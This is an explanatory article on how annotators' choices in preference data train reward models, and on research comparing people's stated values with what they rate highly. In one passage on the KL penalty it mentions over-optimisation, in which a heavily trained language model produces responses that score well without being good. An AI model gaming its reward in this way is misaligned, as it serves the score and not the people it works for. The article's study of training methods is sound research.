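# Stated and revealed values in the preference data that trains language models

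## How annotators' choices become a reward model

Language models learn to predict what comes next in text, but this alone does not make them useful assistants, so developers of chat models train them further. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators, who are usually paid contractors, compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their recorded choices are called preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from this data to give any response a single score. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

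An annotator may say in a survey that an AI should above all be factual, then pick the warmer and less accurate of two answers. The reward model learns from that choice. How far annotators' stated values diverge from their choices, and which values end up in the reward model's score, depend partly on the annotators and partly on the training method, which is the easier place to start.

### Collecting the choices

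*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the textbook case. It explains how a team at OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses without ties yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team dropped tied pairs and trained the reward model on the rest.

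Other developers ask for the choice differently. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so annotators must favor one answer. Chat products sometimes show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better. Developers mostly reduce these responses to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject reports that Meta kept the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

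As Lambert points out, a response labeled "chosen" only has to be preferred to the alternatives the annotator saw, so the chosen and rejected responses may all be wrong.

### Turning choices into scores

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model (the base model), removes the final layer, which would output a probability for each possible next word, and puts in a layer that outputs one number. At first the number means nothing. Training gives it a meaning through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model every item has a score r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

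P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3.7 on its own tells nobody whether a response is good. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention: they shifted the scores so that the contractors' handwritten answers averaged zero.)

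Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator made:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose 100 annotators see the same two responses, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. The reward model minimizes its loss by predicting a 60% chance for A. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so the gap settles at ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The average loss over the 100 choices is 0.693 with no gap and 0.673 at a gap of 0.41. At a gap of 2, the model predicts a nearly 90% chance for A, and the loss rises to 0.927 because each of the 40 choices of B now incurs a large penalty.

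Real datasets rarely contain a split like this for any one pair. For most InstructGPT comparisons, the team collected only one contractor's judgement, so a reward model has to learn the 60–40 split from contractors' differing choices on many similar pairs. The choices are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted other contractors' choices with about 70% accuracy. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation".

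### Training the language model on the scores

Once the reward model exists, the annotators can go home, at least until the next round. In the last stage of the InstructGPT pipeline the language model worked through some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. It produced a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise was, roughly:

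average score − β × (drift from the starting model)

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which a language model trained hard enough to maximise the score will produce responses that score well without being good.

The size of β matters a good deal for values, because a small β can turn a 60–40 split among people into something close to a rule in the model. In theory, the optimal model under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β) and then rescales. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If the starting model produced the two earlier responses equally often, their score gap of 0.41 would lead the optimal model to produce A more than 600 million times as often as B. Practical training runs stop short of the optimum,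 but they push the model in the same direction.

### Where stated values can get in

The loss uses only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response from each comparison. It leaves out who made the choice, their reasons, and what they would say about honesty or kindness in a survey. If one annotator picks response A because it is more truthful and another picks it because it is shorter, both choices affect the scores in the same way. The InstructGPT labelling screen had a box for whether a response expressed a moral judgement, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

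People's stated values can affect the reward model only by changing which choices end up in the data. The most obvious way to change those choices is through the instructions given to annotators. In the InstructGPT project, researchers instructed contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the priority because truthfulness and harmlessness were, in their words, "what we really care about". A contractor who faithfully followed both sets of instructions could have ranked the same two responses in opposite orders, and neither ranking would have been much evidence of that contractor's own values.

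Recruitment affects the reward model earlier and less visibly. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates partly by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a soft cutoff at 75%. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech, and used the answers in selection. This is a rare case in which annotators' statements about themselves made a difference, though they affected who was hired and not how anyone's choices counted.

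Filtering also shapes the data. The InstructGPT contractors skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and buyers of preference data commonly reject much of the first batches because they fall short of the buyer's own standard of quality. The wording of the task matters too. Under the evaluation instructions, contractors settled borderline cases by asking which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. Asking which response was truer might well have produced different winners.

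Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of labellers, and that those preferences were influenced by the instructions, the paid job and the people who gave the orders. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert says it is still an open question whether annotators in general follow their instructions or their own values. He adds that outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its annotators received, because companies do not disclose that part of the process.

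### Preferences, values and opinions

A stated preference is what a person says they value or want from an AI, in a survey or in their own words. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices or ratings, given assumptions about how they choose.

Suppose an annotator sees the prompt "Should my city ban cars from its centre?" Response A sets out the case for and against, and response B argues for a ban. The annotator supports a ban, which is an opinion, a position on a particular question. She supports it because she puts public health ahead of drivers' convenience, which reflects a value, a standard she applies across many questions and weighs against other standards. She still picks response A because she does not want a chatbot to lecture people. Her pick is a preference, a ranking of one option above another. Of the three, only the preference is used to train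 the reward model. From that alone, an observer could wrongly infer that she opposes the ban, has no view on it, or just likes longer answers.

Writers in this field use "stated" and "revealed" loosely. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, although their reward model learned from rankings. "Value" is also ambiguous, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in ordinary speech it often means a moral principle, so a high value in the first sense is not evidence of a moral principle.

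*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people and then had them rate chatbot responses. The paper explains in a footnote that economists use "revealed preference" for the assumptions that allow someone to infer preferences from choices. The PRISM team observed ratings of particular responses in particular conversations, so they used the term "contextual preference" instead.

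A reward model can go wrong at the step from annotators' choices to an inferred score. Bradley–Terry makes the sort of assumption the economists have in mind, treating each choice as the product of a single underlying score plus chance. The score is an inference from many observed choices, and it can be called a "revealed preference" only as far as that assumption holds. As Lambert notes, the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things.

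### Where human choices still count

By 2026 much of the feedback no longer came from people. AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses, has become the default, according to Lambert in *Lecture 7*. One reason is cost. He estimates that a piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, and the AI equivalent less than a cent. Developers also write down values and train models towards the text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and says that its content "directly shapes" how Claude behaves. For individual prompts, many developers use rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge checks a response against. Stated values therefore influence training much more directly than they did in 2022, though they are mostly the developer's and not the annotators'.

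Developers still use human choices in several ways. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models. Anthropic (2026) also reports on its Transparency Hub that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports. Neither document gives the share of judgements that people make, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In *Lecture 7*, he reports that leading labs treat human preference data as an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy, and that recent research favours sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI.

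Developers also use people's choices to build and check the AI judges and rubrics that substitute for them. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) trains AI judges on preference labels accompanied by a sentence or two of human-written reasons, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not use. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences to train a model that writes rubrics. In its tests, general rubrics written in advance by people predicted human preferences hardly better than chance, and rubrics tailored to each query did substantially better. People's choices are also used to evaluate models. Lambert reports that Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks models by users' pairwise votes, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

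Choices may also reflect things that written criteria leave out. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, sometimes with a rubric and sometimes by choosing between two versions. The researchers had used prompts to produce each piece of work at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. The lawyers' choices matched that order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match. Their rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150 and took more than twice as long to produce. These results come from one profession and one set of rubrics, and the researchers had created the "right" order themselves.

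## What annotators say they value and what they rate highly

Comparing what annotators say they value with what they choose requires data on both from the same people, but most preference datasets contain only the choices. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to link the two. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific and surveyed them about what they wanted from an AI. Of these, 1,396 then talked with a selection of 21 language models and rated the responses.

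Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, the participants had no guidelines on what makes a response good, though they still had the ordinary incentives of paid crowdwork.

### The same attributes in the survey and after each conversation

In the survey, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Other statements covered responses that are helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints, or in line with the participant's own values. (There was also a statement about personalisation, which the researchers dropped from the later questions because the models in the study were not personalised.)

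Each participant then held about six conversations. Some were on any topic the participant liked, some on their values, and some on a subject that divides people where they live. Up to four models, picked at random, answered the opening message. The participant placed each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and the conversation continued with the top-scoring model. Afterwards the participant rated the top-scoring first answer on the same seven attributes, both for how well it had done on each ("The response was well-written") and for how much each had mattered to their choice ("I chose this response because it was well-written").

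Kirk and colleagues averaged each person's answers across conversations and compared them with the survey. The correlation between an attribute's stated importance and its importance as a reason for choosing ranged from 0.15 for factuality to 0.30 for safety. These correlations are weak, since one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other at 0.30 and about 2% at 0.15. The match was also not specific to the attribute. People's tendency to give factuality as a reason correlated more strongly with the stated importance of good writing (0.20) than with that of factuality itself. Reasons correlated more strongly with perceived performance, at 0.62 to 0.77 for every attribute except safety, where the correlation was 0.40.

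Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may find it hard to say what they want in the abstract, or may give the answer they think researchers hope for. A participant who cares about safety in general may find none of the models safe, may never raise a topic where safety matters, or may find an "anti-woke" model more interesting to talk to during a study.

The correlations are also limited because they compare one self-report with another. Participants themselves report why they chose a response, for example because it was factual. The comparison doesn't use the ratings, which a reward model would learn from.

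### Which features went with higher ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu's working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reanalyses 29,347 scored responses to the opening messages of 7,978 PRISM conversations. Kirk and colleagues had earlier regressed scores on length, formatting and refusals, which explained only 6% of the variation. Chen and colleagues used more features and a tighter comparison.

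They computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven are text proxies, meaning that each stands in for one of the attributes in the survey. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, and for safety they counted cautionary phrases such as "please be careful". The other five features describe things that the survey never mentioned: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, validating phrases such as "great question", and the language of refusals and disclaimers ("as an AI"). They then fitted this regression:

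rating = conversation effect + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation effect controls for everything that the responses in one conversation share, including the prompt and how generously the participant scores. The weights therefore come only from differences between answers that the same person scored side by side for the same question. The model effect controls for how highly the model that wrote the response is rated in general, and the position effect controls for where the response appeared on the screen. Each weight is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature, holding the other features fixed.

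Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points, followed by relevance to the prompt at 3.69, lists and headings at 1.93, and coherence at 1.58. Refusal or disclaimer language had a weight of −2.14. Caution markers had no detectable relationship with ratings, with a weight of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.16.

Length mattered even though the researchers had told the models to keep answers to about 50 words. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the weight on length was smaller but still clear at 1.84 points. These results don't show that length was the main thing people were rating. Scores within a conversation typically spanned 52 points, and the whole regression explained about 26% of the variation within conversations. Model identity and screen position alone explained 19.5%. Adding the seven text proxies to these raised the figure to 22.6%, and adding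 the five features nobody had asked about raised it to 23.1%.

### Cues and perceived attributes

Survey participants gave safety an average importance of 80 out of 100, but when they rated responses, the weight on caution markers was 0.05. These results are not evidence of hypocrisy or a lack of self-knowledge. A model of how people judge things they cannot observe directly helps explain why.

Chen and colleagues use the lens model of judgement, which they trace to a 1955 paper by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. A reader usually cannot see directly how factual an answer is, so she infers it from cues such as dates, names, a confident tone or a good deal of detail. Her overall judgement then depends on how factual the answer seems to her. The same cue can affect how she perceives several attributes, and each of those perceptions can also depend on other cues.

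Researchers in this tradition use many of a person's judgements to estimate how heavily she weighs each cue, then compare the estimates with the weights she says she used. Chen and colleagues summarise such studies as showing real but partial self-insight. The two sets of weights can match poorly because the person does not know what drives her judgements, because she judges inconsistently, or because the researcher has measured cues that have little to do with the attribute she was talking about.

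PRISM allows a test of that last possibility, because participants rated how factual, safe or creative they found the response they chose. Chen and colleagues checked whether each text proxy was associated with the perception it was meant to represent. Most of the associations were very weak. Numbers and capitalised words had an association of 0.01 with perceived factuality, on a standardised scale where 0 means no relationship. The association for length was much larger, at 0.09, but still small. People seem to have thought longer answers were more informative, and with answers limited to about 50 words, they may often have been right.

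The association between caution markers and perceived safety was −0.01. One reason may be that the list of markers includes "it is important to note" and similar phrases. Kirk and colleagues found that "its important to" was the most common three-word sequence in the models' responses, and a phrase that common is probably a poor sign of danger. An answer can also be safe without a warning, for instance if it gives the right dose of a medicine, while one full of warnings can still give the wrong dose.

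The weight of 0.05 shows that participants did not reward cautionary phrases, but it doesn't show how much they rewarded safety. No other feature on the list would have shown this either, because even coherence, the strongest correlate of perceived safety, had a correlation of only 0.04. Participants also rated their chosen responses 85 out of 100 for safety on average, so there may have been few unsafe answers for them to mark down.

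### Three ways to measure an attribute

A fairer test asks whether people who say that an attribute matters more to them also reward it more. For this, Chen and colleagues first converted the survey answers into relative priorities, because many participants had put nearly everything close to the top of the scale. Suppose one participant gives factuality 90 and everything else 60, while another gives factuality 90 and everything else 95. Their scores for factuality are identical, but it is the first participant's highest priority and the second's lowest. Subtracting each person's own average, and dividing by the spread of that person's answers, brings out the difference. (Another 33 participants gave all seven attributes the same score, so they had no relative priorities to analyse.)

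They then let the weight on each attribute vary with its priority:

weight for this participant = β + γ × stated priority

β is the weight for someone with an average priority, and γ is how many points higher the weight is for someone whose priority is one standard deviation above average. If γ is zero, people's stated priority for an attribute doesn't predict how they reward it.

With the text proxies, γ averaged 0.09 across the seven attributes (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). As a check, Chen and colleagues shuffled the survey answers among participants 1,000 times, pairing each person's ratings with another participant's priorities. The true pairings did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones.

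Chen and colleagues then measured the same attributes in two other ways. One was a "lens composite", which combines all twelve features, weighting each by how well it predicts what participants perceived. Perceived factuality, for example, would draw on length as well as on numbers and names. The other measure did not use the text. Each model's profile was instead the average of how factual, safe or creative other participants had found its responses. They adjusted for the possibility that people see more of whatever they care about, and built the profiles from one half of the participants before testing them on the other half.

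When each measure was tested separately, the average γ was 0.08 for text proxies, 0.42 for lens composites and 0.93 for profiles. So participants who put a high priority on an attribute did give relatively higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong on it. The table below gives results by attribute from a regression that included all three measures together, which lowers the averages slightly.

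| Attribute | What the text proxy measures | Link between proxy and perceived attribute | γ with text proxy | γ with model profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity of response to prompt | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Well written | Absence of cut-offs, fabricated dialogue and repetition | 0.09 | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Several viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.94 |
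| Safe | Cautionary phrases | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Creative | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Average | | | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The safety row is better evidence against the charge of hypocrisy than any argument about phrases. People who put safety high on their list rated models with a reputation for safety higher, by a margin of 0.88 (standard error 0.27), which is unlikely to be chance. They never saw that reputation, so they must have been responding to something in the answers.

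The profile result could still be misleading if being "strong on safety" just meant being good overall. This is a serious concern because people usually found the same models helpful, factual, safe and well written. Across the 21 models, the average correlation between the seven profiles was 0.92. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, such as safety with creativity, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they instead removed the quality that all seven profiles shared, γ fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. Some of the match is therefore specific to the attribute.

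It is harder to tell how much of the contrast between 0.09 and 0.93 comes from better measurement. The proxies for good writing and for several viewpoints tracked what people perceived at least somewhat, yet stated priorities still failed to predict the weights on them. A model's profile also averages many people's views, which removes much of the noise in any measure of a single response. Participants described only the responses they had chosen, so the profiles leave out a model's losing responses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that averaging and selection remain part of the explanation. They had planned the profile analysis as a secondary check and added the three-way comparison after writing their analysis plan.

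Even at face value, 0.93 points is a modest effect on a 100-point scale. The estimate was smallest for "reflects my values", where γ was 0.17 with a standard error of 0.29. This is to be expected, because a model's reputation among other participants is a poor guide to whether it reflects a particular rater's values. It is a better guide to writing quality, on which people mostly agree.

### What people asked for, and the reasons they gave

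After each conversation, participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback. Chen and colleagues used word-matching rules to pick out requests for shorter or longer answers. They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer answers at least once.

Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The estimated weight was 6.16 points lower for a participant who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations than for one who never did, enough to cancel out the average weight of 5.56. For a participant who asked in one conversation out of five, it would be about 1.2 points lower. The link held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so participants were not merely describing ratings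 they had already given. Participants' relative priorities over the seven attributes added no detectable information about the weight they gave length.

The evidence has some weaknesses. An independent coder confirmed about three quarters of the requests the rules flagged, but the coder's reading implied that the rules caught only about a fifth of all requests. Oddly, requests had no detectable link with the ratings in the conversation they were about. The result still makes sense, because "too long" describes something an annotator can see on the page, while a priority on factuality does not.

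The reasons people gave for their choices, by contrast, closely matched how they perceived the responses but had almost no association with the textual cues behind those perceptions. A participant's rating of "I chose this response because it was factual" had a standardised association of 0.55 with how factual she had found the response, but only 0.03 with the matching text proxy and 0.045 with length. The stated reasons may still be true. Someone can be right that she picked an answer because it seemed informative, without knowing that it seemed informative partly because it was longer. But participants rated both the response's performance and their reasons after choosing, in nearly the same words, so some of the agreement may come from people trying to be consistent.

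The reasons annotators give for their ratings are therefore a poor guide to what they rate highly. If they write "more informative" beside the winning response, a reward model trained on their choices could still learn to favour longer responses.

### Predicting the next choice

Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing something about a participant helps predict that person's choices in conversations held back from the training data. Their baseline pooled everyone's ratings and used no personal information. When two responses had different scores, it picked the higher-rated one 65.8% of the time.

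Stated priorities did little to improve predictions. Combining them with text features lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points, and combining them with the model profiles raised it by 0.02. Demographic details and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Participants' written requests and their record of liking particular models each raised it by 0.13 points, the largest gain from any personal information. Replacing the simple pooled model with a more flexible one, which combines many small decision trees and uses no information about the individual, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

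Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in how they weighed several features, with the largest differences in length. The average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, roughly one participant in eleven would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. Participants held a median of six conversations each, which is too few to identify who those people are. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. The correlations were about as low in simulations that included real differences of the fitted size.

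### Readers' tastes and their choices

A dataset with more choices per person should do better. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people to answer a survey on their reading and then choose between 100 pairs of short literary passages, most of them by human authors. The survey asked how often and why they read, which genres they enjoyed, and how important they found qualities such as rich characters or an original style. Agreement among three people judging the same pairs was low, averaging 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

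Chung and colleagues then tried to predict the readers' choices. A language model fine-tuned on about 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.7% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Methods that used the reader's survey answers, sometimes together with choices, were between about 50% and 63% accurate. They conclude that stated tastes contain some relevant information but offer no benefit over modelling a reader's own choices. They suggest that the survey may have asked the wrong questions, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how statements relate to choices, or that the statements may contradict the choices.

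Those numbers probably overstate the gap. The fine-tuned model went through ten rounds of training, and Chung and colleagues kept the round that scored best on the test pairs, of which each test set had only ten. Random guessing on ten pairs, repeated ten times independently, would produce a best score of about 74% on average. Successive rounds of training are far from independent, so choosing the best round must have inflated the model's score by less than this, but the effect could still be large. Logistic regression, a simpler method with no such selection, reached about 62% from a reader's own choices. That is close to the 61% that OpenAI's model o4-mini scored both when it saw only the reader's survey answers and demographic details and when it used a written profile based on the reader's choices.

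The best survey-based method correctly predicted 63% of new readers' choices. Those readers' survey answers may have contributed little to this result, because the method started from a common set of weights learned from other people's choices and used the answers only to adjust them. The common weights would have captured the tastes that readers shared, such as a liking for suspense and vivid imagery.

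LiteraryTaste and PRISM both suggest that how people rate "original style" or "factual responses" in general only weakly predicts which text they will pick. Neither study gives a clean estimate of the gap between what people say they value and what they choose, and in both it is hard to tell whether the gap comes from the people or from the questions they were asked.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares AI agents that predict people's decisions from written descriptions of their preferences with agents that use their earlier choices. The agents using choices predicted better overall, but the gap was smaller for people who were more patient and more comfortable with AI. The gap was not significant among people whose decisions showed no "behavioural effects", the economists' term for departures from textbook rational choice. For some people, then, a good description seems to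 predict decisions about as well as a record of choices.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that sharper questions would close the gap for everyone. People ranked what drives their wish for AI help with writing, and the researchers compared the rankings with their choices. Urgency ranked first but had a correlation of about zero with the choices. The effort a task required had the strongest correlation, 0.597, but only a middling rank. The average ranks were close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so people failed to notice a large difference more than they reversed the order. Urgency and effort are fairly concrete, and the researchers did not have to estimate them by counting phrases in a text. A mismatch between the words in a survey and the features of a response is therefore a less convincing explanation here. People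 mentioned urgency in 66% of their accounts when they looked back on their decisions, but in 20% of the justifications they gave at the moment of choosing.

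## Why a choice may not show what the annotator values

A choice shows what someone values only if several assumptions hold, so when people's ratings conflict with the priorities they stated in a survey, the ratings are not necessarily better evidence of their values. Economists have argued about those assumptions since the 1930s, and psychologists and survey researchers have found many cases in which they fail.

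### From choices to preferences

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour based on what people choose, without claims about the satisfaction they get from it. Economists call one of its central rules the weak axiom of revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone who follows this rule and picks X when Y is available will never pick Y over X on another occasion. Given enough choices from such a person, an observer can work out how she ranks the options.

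Sensible people break the rule, however. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing. She takes nothing, because taking the last piece of fruit is rude. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple, though she likes apples just as much in both cases. An annotator's judgement can also depend on the alternatives. A blunt answer may look refreshing beside three evasive ones but rude beside a tactful one.

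To infer a preference from an annotator's choice, a developer has to assume that the annotator has a preference that would be much the same next week, that she understood the question as the developer meant it, and that she read both responses. The developer also has to assume that the wording of the question, the order of the responses and the layout of the screen did not change her decision.

Even an attentive annotator with settled views may choose something other than what she likes best. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that Samuelson's approach depends on an "assumption of revelation". *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) explains that this assumption works only if people have a single motive, to pursue their own satisfaction. But people also act out of commitment, moral or religious principle, and respect for social norms. In a prisoner's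 dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet some people cooperate because they think it is right. An observer who assumed they were acting out of self-interest would be wrong about what they want for themselves.

Silva-Leander turns this into a formal argument by giving each person two rankings of the options. One is based on her own interests and sympathies, and the other on what she thinks, on reflection, she ought to prefer. If she picks X over Y, an observer can conclude that at least one ranking puts X ahead, but can't tell which.

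An annotator may enjoy the funnier reply and still choose the duller one because she thinks a chatbot should be careful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, cites earlier experiments in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

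Defenders of revealed preference theory can count anything that moves a person to choose as part of her preference, so that every choice reveals a preference by definition. Silva-Leander points out that "preference" then means little more than behaviour, and that a person's preferences no longer show what would be good for her. Some economists accept this. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, discusses their reply to Sen that the theory was always compatible with people having motives. Their position is reasonable for someone who only wants to forecast which response annotators will pick, but it gives less support to a developer who wants to say that a model has learned human values. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, argue that economists cannot do without mental preferences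 and should study models in which people do not always prefer what they choose.

Choices also depend on beliefs, which is one reason Hausman (2012) rejects the view that a preference is just the ranking implicit in someone's choices. A student's choice of degree, for example, depends on what she expects it to lead to as well as on what she wants. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found a small effect of this kind with self-driving cars. One group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. All three groups then compared clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. The group that saw the crashes favoured caution more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015), but neither differed reliably from the group that saw no video.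 Each group had 46 people after the researchers dropped nearly half of the original 259 participants, mostly through quality checks.

The videos presumably changed what participants expected the car to do, not how much they cared about pedestrians. A reward model trained on their choices could not distinguish a change in expectations from a change in values.

### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and the meaning of "helpful"

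Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this criticism to preference data. They argue that developers should ask whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when interviewers returned months later. Such an answer is called a non-attitude because the person holds no opinion on the question. People give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and surveys get quite different results when they offer "I don't know" as an option.

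One PRISM participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the same reply each time ("Hi there! How can I help you today?"), and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues see no plausible preference that would explain scores across almost the whole scale for a routine greeting.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, based on whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Another PRISM participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the same noncommittal answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Perhaps the answer seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Unlike a score that reflects a non-attitude, such a score gives some information about what the person cares about, but the preference may not hold in other situations.

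The form of a question can reverse a preference that people construct as they answer. In experiments from 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose one gamble over another and then set a higher price on the one they had rejected. Some developers ask annotators to compare responses and others ask for ratings, so the format could determine which response the training data records as preferred.

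Annotators with stable preferences may also interpret the question differently. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that he has failed an exam. One response gives him a revision timetable, another consoles him, and annotators are asked which is more helpful. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "useful for passing next time" picks the timetable, while one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" picks the consolation. They might agree completely about what the student needs and differ only in how they interpret the word.

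It may make sense for a developer to give different users different models if annotators differ in their values, but if they differ in how they read "helpful", the developer should fix the question. Repeating the question won't expose the problem, because each annotator will apply her own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently across groups.

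### How often annotators contradict themselves

To estimate how common these problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored two very similar items in PRISM or in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They used a language model to measure similarity of meaning, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts within a person's scores.

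| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people scored | Chatbot responses | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Similar pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Typical (median) annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The figures for PRISM are hard to reconcile. The overall rate could be far below the median annotator's rate if a few people contributed many consistent pairs. The average gap is harder to explain. If four fifths of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the remaining 136 would have to average nearly 60 points apart or more for the overall average to reach 23.7. Yet the 44 of them that the researchers examined closely averaged 35. One of the published figures probably refers to a different set of pairs.

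In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from 100 people and only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the pairs, so a 15-point gap between those ratings could be correct. The three pairs they judged equivalent are a fairer test. On these, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers attribute the difference to wording. The person might also have known little about reactors and taken the second request for a question about efficiency.

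The scores may also exaggerate the problem for reward models, which usually learn only which response won. If a greeting gets 10 in one PRISM conversation and 100 in another but beats the same kinds of responses both times, the training data consistently marks it as the winner, even though a 15-point test on the raw scores counts the difference as a contradiction.

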